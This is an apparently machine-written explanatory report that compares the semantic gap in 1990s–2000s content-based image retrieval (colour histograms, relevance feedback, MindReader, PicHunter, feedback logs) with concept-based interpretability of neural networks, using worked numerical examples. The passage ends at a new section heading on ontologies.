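# What concept-based interpretability can learn from the semantic gap in image retrieval

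## What was the semantic gap, and why compare it with interpreting neural networks?

Content-based image retrieval finds pictures by measuring the pictures themselves, without using captions or keywords. The field took shape in the early 1990s, when computers could measure the colour, texture and shape in a photograph but could not recognise most of what it showed. The systems returned pictures with similar measurements when people wanted pictures with a certain meaning, a mismatch researchers called the semantic gap.

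Researchers who study neural networks now face a similar problem. An image-classifying network turns each picture into long lists of numbers, and concept-based interpretability is the attempt to connect those numbers with ideas people understand, such as "striped" or "wheel". How much concept-based interpretability researchers can learn from image retrieval depends on how alike the two problems are.

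### How search by content works

*Image Retrieval* (Rui, Huang and Chang, 1999) traces image search to the 1970s, when people described each image by hand and then searched the descriptions with database software. Two problems grew with the collections. Labelling tens or hundreds of thousands of pictures took a vast amount of work. People also perceive the same picture differently, so a searcher's words might not match the labeller's, which Rui and colleagues considered the more basic problem. Searching by content was meant to avoid both. In February 1992, a US National Science Foundation workshop set out research problems for the field. The Mosaic web browser and new digital cameras arrived soon afterwards, and the number of pictures available to ordinary users rose steeply. Research had grown enough by 2000 that *Content-Based Image Retrieval at the End of the Early Years* (Smeulders, Worring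 and colleagues, 2000) reviewed 200 references, and most of the journal papers among them were less than five years old.

A retrieval system begins by reducing every picture in the collection to a feature vector, a list of numbers. Each number is a low-level feature, meaning that a program can compute it directly from the pixels. Some features describe colour. Others describe texture, for example by counting how often two shades of grey occur at a given distance from each other, or shape, for example by breaking an object's outline into waves of different frequency. The user then supplies a query, often an example picture, and the system computes the same numbers for it. A similarity measure compares the query's vector with each stored vector. Smeulders and colleagues give the usual form as

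$$s(F_q, F_d) = g\big(d(F_q, F_d)\big),$$

where $F_q$ and $F_d$ are the feature vectors of the query and of a picture in the database, $d$ is a distance between them, and $g$ is a function that never rises as the distance grows. The system sorts the collection by this score and displays the top of the list. At that point the user looks at the results and decides whether they are any good. Nothing before that step refers to what the pictures show.

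The colour histogram was the best-known feature. It divides the range of possible colours into bins and records how much of the picture falls into each. To compare two histograms, Swain and Ballard (1991), in *Color Indexing*, introduced histogram intersection: take the smaller of the two values in every bin, and add up these minima. For an image histogram $I$ and a model histogram $M$ with $n$ bins, the score is

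$$H(I, M) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \min(I_j, M_j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} M_j}.$$

If each bin holds a share of the picture's area, the shares add up to one, so the denominator is one and the score is one minus half the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding bins. Swain and Ballard chose the minimum because they wanted to recognise a known object against a cluttered background, and clutter in other colours does not lower the score. Smith (1996), in *Color Retrieval Techniques*, tested a version of the measure for image search and also noted that colours missing from the query picture contribute nothing to the score.

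An example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Suppose there are only three bins and the query is a photograph of a sunset.

| Picture | Orange | Dark | Blue | Score against the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset (the query) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Second sunset | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Lamp in a dark room | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

For the second sunset, which has more blue sky, the minima are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.10, which add up to 0.60. For the lamp they are 0.55, 0.30 and 0.10, which add up to 0.95, so the lamp ranks first. In the one respect that the system measures, the lamp is more like the query. Giving the bins different weights would not put the second sunset ahead, because the two pictures tie on dark and blue and the lamp scores higher on orange.

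Smeulders and colleagues also compare sunsets with lamps, but to make a different point. A search for a sunset, they observe, may come down to a search for a large orange disc near the centre of the image, so a program that looks for such discs will often succeed with no representation of the sun or of evening. Lamps are much harder to find, though the two requests seem alike to a lay user, because there is "a whole variety of designs behind a lamp". The orange disc is a proxy cue, a property that goes with a concept in the data at hand but is not the concept. In a collection of holiday landscapes, searching for the disc might find nearly every sunset, but if the collection also had pictures of round orange lamps, the program would return those too. A good result on one query in one collection is therefore weak evidence that a system can find what the user named.

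### The semantic gap and the sensory gap

Smeulders and colleagues define the semantic gap as the mismatch between what a computer can extract from an image and what the image means to a user "in a given situation". They thought that most of the disappointment with early systems arose because designers had not recognised this gap or what it meant for how a system should work.

Because the definition ends with a user and a situation, the gap is not a fixed property of an image or a set of features. *Content-based Image Retrieval and the Semantic Gap in the Deep Learning Era* (Barz and Denzler, 2020) keeps the definition unchanged twenty years later and illustrates it with a painting by Georg Achen of a woman at a castle window. "Room", "black dress", "daydreaming" and "melancholic" all describe the painting correctly, and different viewers will focus on different ones. Text near the picture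 would probably give only the title and the painter, so a person looking for images of daydreaming would miss it. Searching with the painting as the query has the opposite problem, because the query includes everything in the painting and the system cannot tell which part the user cares about.

Shorter definitions of the semantic gap leave out the user's situation. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms during Medical Decision-Making* (2019) describes the gap as a mismatch between the content that a system extracts from an image and the user's semantic interpretation of it. This is accurate but incomplete, and it makes the problem look like a shortage of good features, which enough engineering would fix. Under the fuller definition, a system with excellent features must still determine which of several correct interpretations the user wants in a given situation.

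Smeulders and colleagues distinguish the semantic gap from the sensory gap, which engineering can at least partly close. The sensory gap is the difference between an object in the world and the information in a description that a computer derives from a recording of it. Two different solid objects can produce identical photographs, and one object can produce very different photographs when the light or the viewpoint changes, or when something stands in front of it.

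Swain and Ballard measured a case of this. They stored colour histograms of 66 objects, among them cereal boxes, soup cans and shirts, and used them to identify the objects in 32 new images. The right object came first 29 times and second the other three times. The average match percentile, roughly the share of the other stored objects that the right one outscored, was 99.9, where guessing would give 50. They then simulated dimmer light by multiplying every pixel value by 0.4. The percentile fell to 61.7, not far above chance, although the objects and what people would call them had not changed.

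The fix, based on the physics of light, was to divide each pixel's red, green and blue values by their sum, which cancels out overall brightness. Swain and Ballard then reached a percentile of 98.0 regardless of how bright the light was. But the method became somewhat worse at telling objects apart, because a pale surface and a dark one can now look the same. Smeulders and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off, in which a feature that is unaffected by more kinds of variation can distinguish fewer real differences.

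The sensory and semantic gaps therefore need different remedies. A flawless recording of the lamp's shape and material would close the sensory gap for that lamp. The semantic gap would remain, because the recording contains no information about whether the user wanted a lamp, a warm and quiet mood, or something orange to fill a corner of a page.

### Narrow and broad domains, and three kinds of search

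The width of the semantic gap depends on the image collection. Smeulders and colleagues call a domain narrow if it has "limited and predictable variability in all relevant aspects of its appearance". One example is frontal photographs of faces against a clear background, where geometry, physics and colour constrain how much the faces differ. Photographs of the same people in a crowd form a wider domain, because lighting, viewpoint and clutter also vary. A broad domain has "unlimited and unpredictable variability in its appearance even for the same semantic meaning". Large photo archives come close to this, and in 2000 the images on the internet were the broadest domain available.

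The gap is usually smaller in a narrow domain because designers can build in what they know about it. For faces, they had geometric and statistical models. Comparable models for a broad domain would need an enormous number of variables. Smeulders and colleagues therefore concluded that a search engine for a broad domain should use the user's examples and reactions to identify the narrow domain the user has in mind.

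The distinction also helps to explain why histogram intersection could look so strong in 1991 and so weak a few years later. Swain and Ballard's 66 objects made up a narrow domain, and each object had the same colours in the tests as when it was stored. Swain and Ballard wrote that colour, unlike shape, has no intrinsic tie to an object's class. It makes no sense to model coffee cups in general as red and white, but if your own cup is red and white, colour is a very good way to find it. The three cases in which the right object came second fit this account. The method ranked cans of soup above two cereal boxes and a bottle of detergent above a shirt, and each pair shared colours but nothing else of interest.

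Image search then applied the same formula to large mixed collections, for users who wanted things of a certain kind. Rui and colleagues report that global colour features give too many false positives when a collection is large. Smeulders and colleagues cite experiments in which 64-bin histograms worked for up to about 25,000 images, beyond which too many pictures had similar histograms. The same measure worked less well here because colour and meaning are only loosely related in such collections.

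What the user is trying to do matters as much as the collection. Smeulders and colleagues distinguish three aims:

- In target search the user wants one particular image, or another image of the same object. Catalogues of stamps and of art are typical uses.
- In category search the user wants any good example of a class, such as another chair or another trademark of the same type.
- In search by association the user starts with no definite goal, browses, and refines the request along the way.

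The semantic gap does the most harm to search by association, where the user has no fixed target to compare pictures against and goes by the immediate impression each one makes. These three aims do not cover every search. Smeulders and colleagues mention a study of journalists, who sometimes wanted a picture to accompany a broad story and sometimes a filler that only had to be attractive.

Barz and Denzler later sorted retrieval tasks along the same scale. Finding altered copies of one photograph involves almost no semantic gap. Finding other photographs of the same building involves a moderate gap, which systems can handle by matching distinctive visual details. Finding pictures that belong to the same category in the user's mind is the hard case, and it had received much less research. A claim that image retrieval succeeded or failed therefore means little unless it specifies the task.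 For the hard case, researchers tried several remedies, including adjusting the similarity measure to users' reactions and giving the computer long lists of concepts.

### Activations, directions and four tools

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple function to each sum and passes the results on. In an image classifier, the first layer receives the pixels and the last produces the answer, such as a score for "zebra". An activation is the list of numbers that one layer produces for one input. It resembles a retrieval system's feature vector, such as a colour histogram. An engineer decided what each bin of the histogram would measure, but training sets a network's weights, and nobody chose in advance what any number in an activation would stand for.

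If a layer produces $m$ numbers for each picture, those numbers are the picture's activation, and they place it at a point in a space with $m$ dimensions, the activation space. A direction in that space is a set of $m$ weights. How far a picture lies along a direction is the sum of the numbers in its activation, each multiplied by the matching weight. For example, an activation of (3, 1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8) give 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Researchers work with directions as well as single numbers because networks tend to spread information over many units. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, explains that vectors capture this better than single units do.

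This report often refers to four tools for finding concepts in activations. One is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a concept from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. If the probe can tell pictures with stripes from pictures without them, the activations contain some information correlated with stripes.

A concept vector is a direction that a researcher takes to represent a concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) obtain one in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* by training a linear classifier to separate a network's activations for, say, striped pictures from its activations for random pictures. The concept vector is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups.

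A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named concepts and then computes its answer from those predictions. The arithmetic can be the same as in a probe. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) distinguishes the two by how they are trained. A probe uses concept labels after the network has been trained, while a bottleneck model learns from them during training.

A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. In the notation of *Dictionary Learning* (2025), an activation equals $D\alpha + \epsilon$, where the columns of $D$ are the dictionary's directions, $\alpha$ lists the amount of each direction and is mostly zeros, and $\epsilon$ is the part of the activation that $D\alpha$ leaves out.

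The first three tools need someone to choose the concepts and supply examples or labels. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that this is a restriction when nobody knows beforehand which visual cues matter. With a sparse autoencoder, the naming comes last. *Concepts from Representations* (2026), for example, collects the pictures that score highest on a dictionary entry and has a multimodal language model summarise what they share.

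### What the two problems have in common

Kim and colleagues start from a problem that a retrieval researcher of the 1990s would have recognised. They write that many systems operate on low-level features, such as pixel values, that do not correspond to the high-level concepts people easily understand. They represent a model's state in one vector space, $E_m$, and human thought in another, $E_h$, whose dimensions are an unknown set of human concepts. An interpretation is then a function $g: E_m \to E_h$. They add that $g$ need not be perfect and cannot cover every concept a person might have.

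If colour and texture measurements replace activations, Kim and colleagues' description of two spaces comes close to describing what a retrieval system needs. The substitution is an inference. Kim and colleagues were writing about how to understand a trained model, and their two spaces leave out the "given situation" that Smeulders and colleagues included in the semantic gap. Still, both fields start with a vector that a machine can compute and aim for a concept that a person would use, and in both, someone has to show that the two correspond.

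Kim and colleagues check their concept vectors with image retrieval itself, using activations as the features and a concept vector as the query. They sort pictures by the cosine similarity between each picture's activation and the vector, which measures how nearly the two point the same way. When they sorted pictures of stripes using a vector trained on pictures of chief executives, the top three were pinstripes, which they connect with the suits or ties that an executive may wear. A vector trained on pictures of female models ranked three pictures of women in neckties highest among pictures of neckties. The executive vector had picked up something that goes with executives in photographs, much as the orange disc goes with sunsets. Kim and colleagues suggest using such rankings to expose biases in the example pictures.

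Few papers deal with both fields, and most of those present tools. *Are They the Same Picture?* (2024) adapts concept bottleneck models to image retrieval so that a person can correct the concepts a search depends on. *Concept Retrieval* (2025) looks for pictures that share a concept with a given picture, using an existing space of image vectors without a vocabulary of labels, and presents the task as a generalisation of image retrieval. These papers show that methods can move from one field to the other. Whether the disappointing results in image retrieval should worry interpretability researchers is a separate question, and the answer depends on a difference in how the two fields judge success.

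### Who or what decides whether it worked

In image retrieval, the user decides whether a search has succeeded. Smeulders and colleagues call a session truly successful when it ends with the user's search goal on the screen. If someone wants sunsets and gets them, it doesn't matter to that person that the program was matching orange discs.

An explanation of a network also has to satisfy a reader, but it makes a claim about the network that can be false even if the reader is satisfied. Interpretability researchers call these two requirements plausibility and faithfulness, terms that *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) takes from a 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg. Plausibility is how satisfied people are with an explanation, and faithfulness is how accurately it describes the model's internal reasoning. Much of the recent discussion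 concerns explanations that language models write about themselves, but the distinction applies equally well to a direction labeled "sunset".

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in some layer and proposes that it represents "sunset", and that the network relies on it when it labels a picture "evening". This explanation can fail because the pictures that score highest along the direction have nothing in common that anyone can name. It can also seem convincing and still be wrong. The top pictures may all be sunsets although the direction tracks orange discs, or the later layers may not use the direction at all. Adding pictures of lamps to the collection could expose the first error, but looking at top-ranked pictures can't reveal the second, because it depends on what the later layers do with the direction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes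 the general point that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive and still miss the computations that produced the output.

A retrieval engineer could thus accept the orange disc as a shortcut that works. For someone interpreting a network that computes "orange disc", reporting "sunset" is a mistake, even if the two agree on every picture in the test collection. "Orange disc" is the right thing to report, though it makes the network look less clever. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model can give a wrong answer together with a faithful explanation, one that accurately reflects how it reached that answer. For anyone trying to repair the model, a faithful explanation that reveals bad reasoning is more useful than a pleasing one that credits the model with reasoning it didn't use.

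In both fields, a method can return a result even when it has found nothing meaningful. A ranking always has a first place, and Kim and colleagues warn that even a randomly chosen set of images will produce a concept vector. In retrieval, the user can spot an empty result by looking at it. In interpretability, the check can't rely on the reader's impression, and it must be able to refute the explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states this second condition explicitly, while also treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. One candidate for the check comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. For the supposed sunset direction, the observer could try to predict the network's answer to a picture of a round orange lamp.

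## Why did relevance feedback not close the gap?

Relevance feedback is a search loop in which the user marks some of the results as relevant or irrelevant, and the system adjusts the query or the similarity measure and searches again. Text search engines used the method before image researchers took it up in the 1990s. It seemed to suit pictures especially well because, if the right interpretation of a picture depends on the user and the situation, asking the user is an obvious way to find it.

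Feedback improved image search, often within a single round. But a system mostly uses the user's marks to decide which of its existing measurements to emphasise, and the marks can't supply a measurement it lacks. A system that could only reweight the three colour bins would never rank the second sunset above the lamp, no matter how many results the user marked.

### From marks to weights

In earlier systems, users had to decide how much weight to give colour, texture and shape. Rui, Huang and colleagues' *Relevance Feedback* (1998) argues that this asked too much of them. Someone looking for a fresh apple might manage it, because apples have a typical colour and shape, but someone looking for an ancient vase with an elaborate design probably could not. People also disagree about which of two textures is more similar to a third, depending on whether they care about contrast or fine detail,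 so no fixed set of weights would suit everyone.

The 1998 system describes every picture in several ways. For colour, it uses two representations, a histogram and a short list of statistics called colour moments. Each representation is a vector. Before any search, the system puts the vector's components on a common scale by subtracting each component's average over the collection and dividing by three times its standard deviation. This prevents one extreme picture from squeezing all the others into a narrow range, which would happen with the simpler method of scaling by the smallest and largest values. The system also rescales the similarity scores so that no representation dominates just because its numbers are large.

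The first search gives every representation the same weight. A picture's overall similarity to the query is

$$S = \sum_i \sum_j W_{ij}\, S(r_{ij}),$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the $j$-th representation of feature $i$, $S(r_{ij})$ is the similarity according to that representation alone, and $W_{ij}$ is its weight. The system shows the highest-scoring pictures, and the user marks each one as highly relevant, relevant, no opinion, non-relevant or highly non-relevant. Each mark carries a score, positive for the first two, zero for no opinion and negative for the last two. Rui and colleagues describe the exact values as arbitrary, though they worked well in practice.

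To revise the weights, the system re-ranks the collection by each representation separately, then checks how much the top of each list overlaps with the pictures the user liked. In an invented example with possible scores of 3, 1, 0, −1 and −3, a user marks picture A highly relevant (3), B relevant (1), C no opinion (0) and D highly non-relevant (−3).

| Ranking by | Top four | Sum of the user's scores | New weight |
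|---|---|---|---|
| Colour alone | A, D, E, F | 3 − 3 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.0 |
| Texture alone | B, C, E, G | 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 1 | 0.2 |
| Shape alone | A, B, G, H | 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 4 | 0.8 |

The system changes any negative sum to zero and divides each sum by the total, so that the weights add up to one. Shape dominates the next search. Pictures E to H contribute nothing to the weights because the user hasn't seen them. If G and H are exactly what the user wants, finding them can't add to shape's weight until a later round.

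A second adjustment works inside each representation. The system takes the pictures marked relevant or highly relevant and measures how much each component varies among them. If they all have nearly the same value, that component is probably part of what the user has in mind. If the values are scattered, it probably isn't. The weight of component $k$ is therefore

$$W_{ijk} = \frac{1}{\sigma_{ijk}},$$

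where $\sigma_{ijk}$ is the standard deviation among the relevant pictures, and the system again divides by the total. Suppose a representation has just two components, hue and coarseness of texture, and three relevant pictures have hues of 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 and textures of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The standard deviations are 0.01 and about 0.35, so the raw weights are 100 and about 2.85. After division, hue has a weight of about 0.97 and texture about 0.03. From three marks, the system has concluded that this user cares almost entirely about hue.

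According to Rui and colleagues, relevance feedback meant that the user no longer had to specify weights and the computer was "no longer required to understand the high level concept". The second claim holds only if some set of weights can stand in for the concept, and their main experiment didn't test that.

### What the experiments measured

Rui and colleagues used two collections. The first was a fairly small set of images of ancient African and Peruvian artefacts from the Fowler Museum of Cultural History in Los Angeles. The system could measure colour, texture and shape sensibly in these images, which gave six representations. The second was a large set of stock photographs from the Corel Corporation. These were too varied for reliable measurements of shape, so the system had only three representations, two of colour and one of texture. According to the abstract of the 1998 paper, the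 experiments used more than 70,000 images.

A computer played the user in the main test. The researchers first chose a set of weights and kept them hidden from the retrieval system. They ran a search with the hidden weights and treated the resulting list as what the user truly wanted, and people graded the pictures in it. The system then started from equal weights and received feedback based on those grades. After each round, the researchers computed a convergence ratio:

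$$\text{convergence ratio} = \frac{\text{weighted count of relevant pictures found}}{\text{weighted count in the ideal list}} \times 100\%,$$

in which highly relevant pictures counted for more than relevant ones.

The ratio rose most after the first round in every case, and the next two rounds added little. Showing more pictures per round made the first gain larger, because the user then marked more pictures. When the hidden weights were further from equal, the system gained more from feedback but ended with a lower ratio. The system also did worse on the Corel pictures, which Rui and colleagues attributed to the size of the collection and the smaller number of representations.

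These results show that the algorithm can recover a preference expressed as weights on its own features. The task was smaller than the size of the collections suggests. The weights must add up to one, so the algorithm had to recover only two free numbers for the Corel pictures and five for the museum's. The search system itself had produced the list of wanted pictures, so the simulated user could want only what the features could express. Even a convergence ratio of 100% would not show how well any weighting of colour and texture captures "glacier". Rui and colleagues acknowledge that their technique works "under the assumption that high-level concepts can be captured by low-level features", which was the assumption in doubt.

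Rui and colleagues also had users from computer vision, art, library science and industry compare the feedback system with one whose weights stayed fixed. All of them rated feedback much higher at capturing what they wanted. The paper gives no figures for these ratings, and comparing the same kind of search with and without feedback can't show how much of the gap remained. Still, the ratings are better evidence that feedback was useful than the simulation is. In one example the query was a photograph of a glacier, and the first results included several buildings. After one round of feedback, many more of the results showed ice or water. The user could get such pictures without knowing what a colour moment is, which was a real improvement on earlier systems.

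Other researchers often simulated users with a collection already sorted into categories, such as "castles" or "roses" in the Corel set, and counted a result as relevant if it shared the query's category. This was a fairer test of meaning because people had chosen the categories without reference to the system's features, although the Corel collection had faults of its own. Each group also tended to select its own categories, which made results hard to compare. Karthik and Jawahar complained in *Analysis of Relevance Feedback in Content Based Image Retrieval* (2006) that there were still few ways to compare feedback algorithms. They defined convergence by how much the weights change, which can show that a system has settled but not whether it has found what the user meant.

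### Relations between measurements

A weight on each component can stretch or shrink a feature space along its axes. But users may care about a relation between two measurements, as Ishikawa, Subramanya and Faloutsos pointed out in *MindReader* (1998). One of their examples is a medical researcher looking for "mildly overweight patients", who can't be identified by height or weight alone.

For example, suppose the researcher marks three patients as relevant. The first is 160 cm tall and weighs 69 kg, the second is 170 cm and 78 kg, and the third is 180 cm and 87 kg, so the average is 170 cm and 78 kg. A new patient who is 160 cm tall and weighs 87 kg is far more than mildly overweight, but differs from the average by 10 cm and 9 kg, just as the third patient does. The system will therefore treat these two patients as equally far from the average, whatever weights it puts on height and body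 weight, even though only the third patient is a perfect match.

MindReader handles such cases with a more general distance between a picture $x$ and a query point $q$,

$$D(x, q) = (x - q)^{T} M (x - q),$$

where $M$ is a symmetric matrix. The entries on its diagonal act as ordinary weights, and the others let the system treat a combination of measurements as important. MindReader chooses $q$ and $M$ to make the marked examples as close to $q$ as possible, with the determinant of $M$ fixed at one, because otherwise the system could make every distance zero. The best $q$ is the average of the examples, weighted by how relevant the user found them. The best $M$ is proportional to $C^{-1}$, the inverse of the examples' covariance matrix, which records how each pair of measurements varies together.

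The result is known as the Mahalanobis distance. It is equivalent to whitening the feature space (rotating and rescaling it until the relevant examples vary equally in all directions) and then measuring ordinary distance. If $M$ is diagonal, the same optimisation gives weights of $1/\sigma^2$ instead of the $1/\sigma$ that Rui and colleagues had chosen by intuition. In the earlier example with three pictures, hue would then have a weight of about 0.999.

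This flexibility requires many examples. The three patients lie exactly on a straight line, so their covariance matrix has no inverse and the formula breaks down. For $n$ measurements the matrix has $n(n+1)/2$ different entries, or 2,080 for a 64-bin colour histogram. Inverting it takes at least $n + 1$ examples, here 65, and estimating it sensibly takes many more. Few people will mark 65 relevant pictures to complete one search.

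Rui and Huang (2000), in *Optimizing Learning in Image Retrieval*, later derived explicit solutions for the parameters that best fit the user's marks, and reported good results on 17,000 varied images. The parameters still applied to features such as colour and texture. A better formula could make fuller use of those features but would not change what they record.

### Searching for one particular picture

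PicHunter started from a different idea. Instead of asking which measurements matter, it asked which picture the user is looking for. Cox, Miller and colleagues (1996), in *Target Testing and the PicHunter Bayesian Multimedia Retrieval System*, assumed that the user has one target in mind, and gave every picture in the collection a probability of being that target. Each action by the user changes the probabilities according to Bayes' rule:

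$$P(T = T_i \mid H_t) = \frac{P(A_t \mid T = T_i, D_t)\; P(T = T_i \mid H_{t-1})}{\sum_j P(A_t \mid T = T_j, D_t)\; P(T = T_j \mid H_{t-1})}.$$

Here $T_i$ is a candidate picture, $D_t$ is the set of pictures on display in round $t$, $A_t$ is what the user does in response, and $H_t$ is the session history so far. A picture becomes more probable if someone looking for it would likely have acted as the user just did.

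Suppose a collection has four pictures, each with a 0.25 probability of being the one the user wants. The system displays two pictures and the user picks the left one. If a person looking for picture 1 or 2 would pick the left one 80% of the time, and a person looking for picture 3 or 4 only 20% of the time, the probabilities become 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Each round starts from the previous round's probabilities, so the system retains information from the whole session. Many feedback methods of the time used only the latest round's feedback.

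Cox and colleagues also proposed a way to measure success that avoids the circularity of hidden weights. In target testing, a user looks for a randomly chosen picture, and the score is the average number of pictures the user examines before finding it. The natural baseline is $(n+1)/2$, the average for someone going through $n$ pictures in random order. A real person has to recognise the target, and nobody can mistake a nearly right picture for success. But the test covers only target search, so a system could do very well on it and still have no useful representation of "chair".

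The semantic gap reappears in the likelihood, the 80% and 20% in the example. To estimate such numbers, the system needs a model of how people choose, and a model based on measured similarity assumes that they choose by the properties the system measures. A user looking for a wedding may pick a picture of a grey church because of its theme. If the model compares colours, it will raise the probability of other grey buildings, so the system will reach the wrong conclusion even though it applies Bayes' rule correctly. This problem is milder than in a system that relies on a single example, because the user can keep making choices and some will agree with the model. But the features still limit what the search can find.

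### Few marks, varied negatives and changing minds

A typical round of feedback yields perhaps 10 or 20 marks, many of them negative. The features may have dozens or hundreds of components, and with so few examples, some components will agree across the relevant pictures by accident. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that there are 50 independent yes-or-no properties, each true of half the pictures in a collection. Three relevant pictures have a one in four chance of agreeing on any property that doesn't matter to the user, so on average they will agree on about 12 irrelevant properties. With ten relevant pictures, the average falls to about 0.1. The inverse-spread rule would give heavy weights to the 12 accidental agreements, and also to a proxy cue, such as a pale blue colour that all the marked glaciers share. More marks would remove most of the accidents, but they would remove the proxy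 cue only if the user happened to see and mark a glacier of another colour or something pale blue that wasn't a glacier. Fitting a probe to a network's activations is similar, since a probe also learns weights on fixed measurements from labelled examples.

Negative marks are hard to use for a different reason. Pictures of horses have something in common, but other pictures may show cars, beaches, kitchens or anything else. The classic formula from text search moves the query towards the average relevant example and away from the average irrelevant one, which can fail badly with images. If the relevant pictures have values of 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52 on some feature, and two irrelevant pictures have values of 0.1 and 0.9, the average irrelevant value is 0.5. That is in the middle of the relevant values, so the system would try to move away from the pictures the user wants.

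Standard linear discriminant analysis fails here too, since it looks for directions along which the averages of two classes are far apart, and these averages coincide. Biased discriminant analysis, which Xiang Sean Zhou and Thomas Huang proposed in 2001, treats the two sides differently. It seeks a projection $W$ of the feature space that maximises

$$\frac{|W^{T} S_N W|}{|W^{T} S_P W|},$$

where $S_P$ measures how far the relevant examples lie from their own average, and $S_N$ measures how far the irrelevant examples lie from that same average of the relevant ones. The relevant pictures should form a tight cluster, and the irrelevant ones should be far from it in any direction, with no need to resemble each other. In the example, the two irrelevant pictures contribute 0.16 each to the numerator, which gives 0.32. The relevant ones give 0.0004 + 0 + 0.0004 = 0.0008. The ratio is 400, so the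 method recognises the feature as useful.

This is a better description of what a searcher's marks mean, but it helps only if the relevant pictures form one cluster. Someone looking for roses may want red ones and yellow ones, which form two groups on a scale of hue, with other flowers in between. A method that assumes one cluster will either stretch it to include those other flowers or treat hue as irrelevant. Having too few examples is again a problem, because $S_P$ has as many entries to estimate as MindReader's covariance matrix.

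Other systems trained a support vector machine, a classifier that places a boundary between relevant and irrelevant pictures. To learn quickly, some asked the user about the pictures closest to the boundary, where the classification was least certain. But these pictures are often mediocre search results, and users have limited patience for them because they came to find good ones. Showing the best results instead gives the system little new information, because it already classifies them as relevant. Hoi and Lyu (2004), in *A Novel Log-based Relevance Feedback Technique in Content-based Image Retrieval*, observed that ordinary feedback needed many rounds to give satisfactory results, which took time and could bore users. The first-round gains in the 1998 simulation don't contradict this, because the simulated user's wishes could always be expressed in the system's features.

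Users may also change their minds. The 1998 simulation assumed that the user wants the same thing throughout, which is not true of search by association. Someone might start with glaciers, notice a mountain lake and continue from there, so the marks from earlier rounds no longer match what they want. This can be a bigger problem for a system that keeps feedback from earlier rounds than for one that discards it. With the probabilities in the PicHunter example, each choice multiplies the odds between two groups of pictures by four. After two choices in favour of glaciers, the odds are 16 to 1, and the user must make two choices the other way to bring them back to even.

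### Learning from other people's searches

Most feedback systems discarded what they had learned at the end of a session. If a hundred people searched for horses, the hundredth had to teach the system as much as the first. Hoi and Lyu proposed keeping a log of users' marks and using it in later searches, along with the pictures' features.

A log of past feedback sessions can supply information that feature weights cannot. Suppose several people mark a red rose and a yellow rose as relevant in the same sessions. When a new user marks the red rose, the system can bring up the yellow one, even if the two pictures are far apart in every feature it measures. The connection comes from people who saw what was in the pictures, so it doesn't have to be expressible in colour and texture. Logs address the missing information more directly than the other remedies considered here.

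Squire and colleagues used logs in a more limited way, to choose better weights for the existing features. They compared the problem to market basket analysis, in which a supermarket studies which goods customers buy together. Two pictures that a user marks in the same query step are like two items in a basket. If such pictures tend to share a feature, that feature is given more weight. In experiments with existing log files, the new weights improved results significantly. This approach can also help with pictures that nobody has marked, because the weights apply to the whole collection. But it doesn't keep the direct links between particular pictures, and it is again limited to what the features measure.

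Direct links have the opposite weakness, poor coverage. If 1,000 sessions produce 20 marks each, the 20,000 marks could cover at most 2% of a collection of a million pictures, and probably less, since popular results would appear in many sessions. A newly added picture has no history. Earlier users may also have had different aims. Two pictures that one person marked together for a calendar might have nothing in common for somebody studying plants, so combining logs from many people averages over the users' situations, which the definition of the semantic gap explicitly includes.

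Researchers later combined these ideas in several systems and tested them with people. *Relevance Feedback in Conceptual Image Retrieval* (Torres and Reis, 2008) reports a user evaluation of feedback in a system where weighted associations connected a layer of thesaurus terms to a layer of image regions. These associations let the system record that a region shows a horse, which a system that only adjusts a distance between colour histograms can't do.

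Suditu and Fleuret (2016), in *Adaptive Relevance Feedback for Large-scale Image Retrieval*, worked on a much larger scale. Their system adjusts the balance between exploring new parts of the collection and exploiting what it has already learned, according to how consistent its internal state is from one round to the next. If the user's choices stay consistent, the system can concentrate on one part of the collection. If they don't, it can search more widely, which makes sense whether the early guess was poor or the user has changed their mind. It also tunes its similarity measure using logs of past sessions. Suditu and Fleuret ran many evaluations with users on collections of 60,000 and one million images, so feedback remained workable on large and varied collections. Newer systems can apply the same kinds of update to features learned by neural networks, and the user's marks then select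 among much richer measurements.

Using logs partly reversed the original plan to do without hand labelling, because relevance marks are themselves labels made by hand. People produce them in the course of their own searches, so collecting them takes little extra work, but the labels have no names. A log may show that forty pictures belong together without recording that they are all pictures of horses, or that a horse is an animal, so it cannot help a user who types "animal".

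## Why did ontologies and large concept vocabularies not close the gap?

In the 2000s, many researchers tried to supply the concept names that feedback logs lacked. They listed concepts such as "horse", "snow" and "building", and for each one they trained a classifier, called a concept detector, to estimate whether a picture or video shot showed it. They connected the concepts with an ontology, a formal list of concepts and their relations. Users could then search by typing words, and nobody had to label the whole collection by hand.

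This work produced useful search tools and, later, training data for much better ones, but it did not close the semantic gap. The lists often lacked the concept people wanted, many detectors failed on unfamiliar material, and much of what people asked for was not visible in the picture.

### From a typed word to a ranked list

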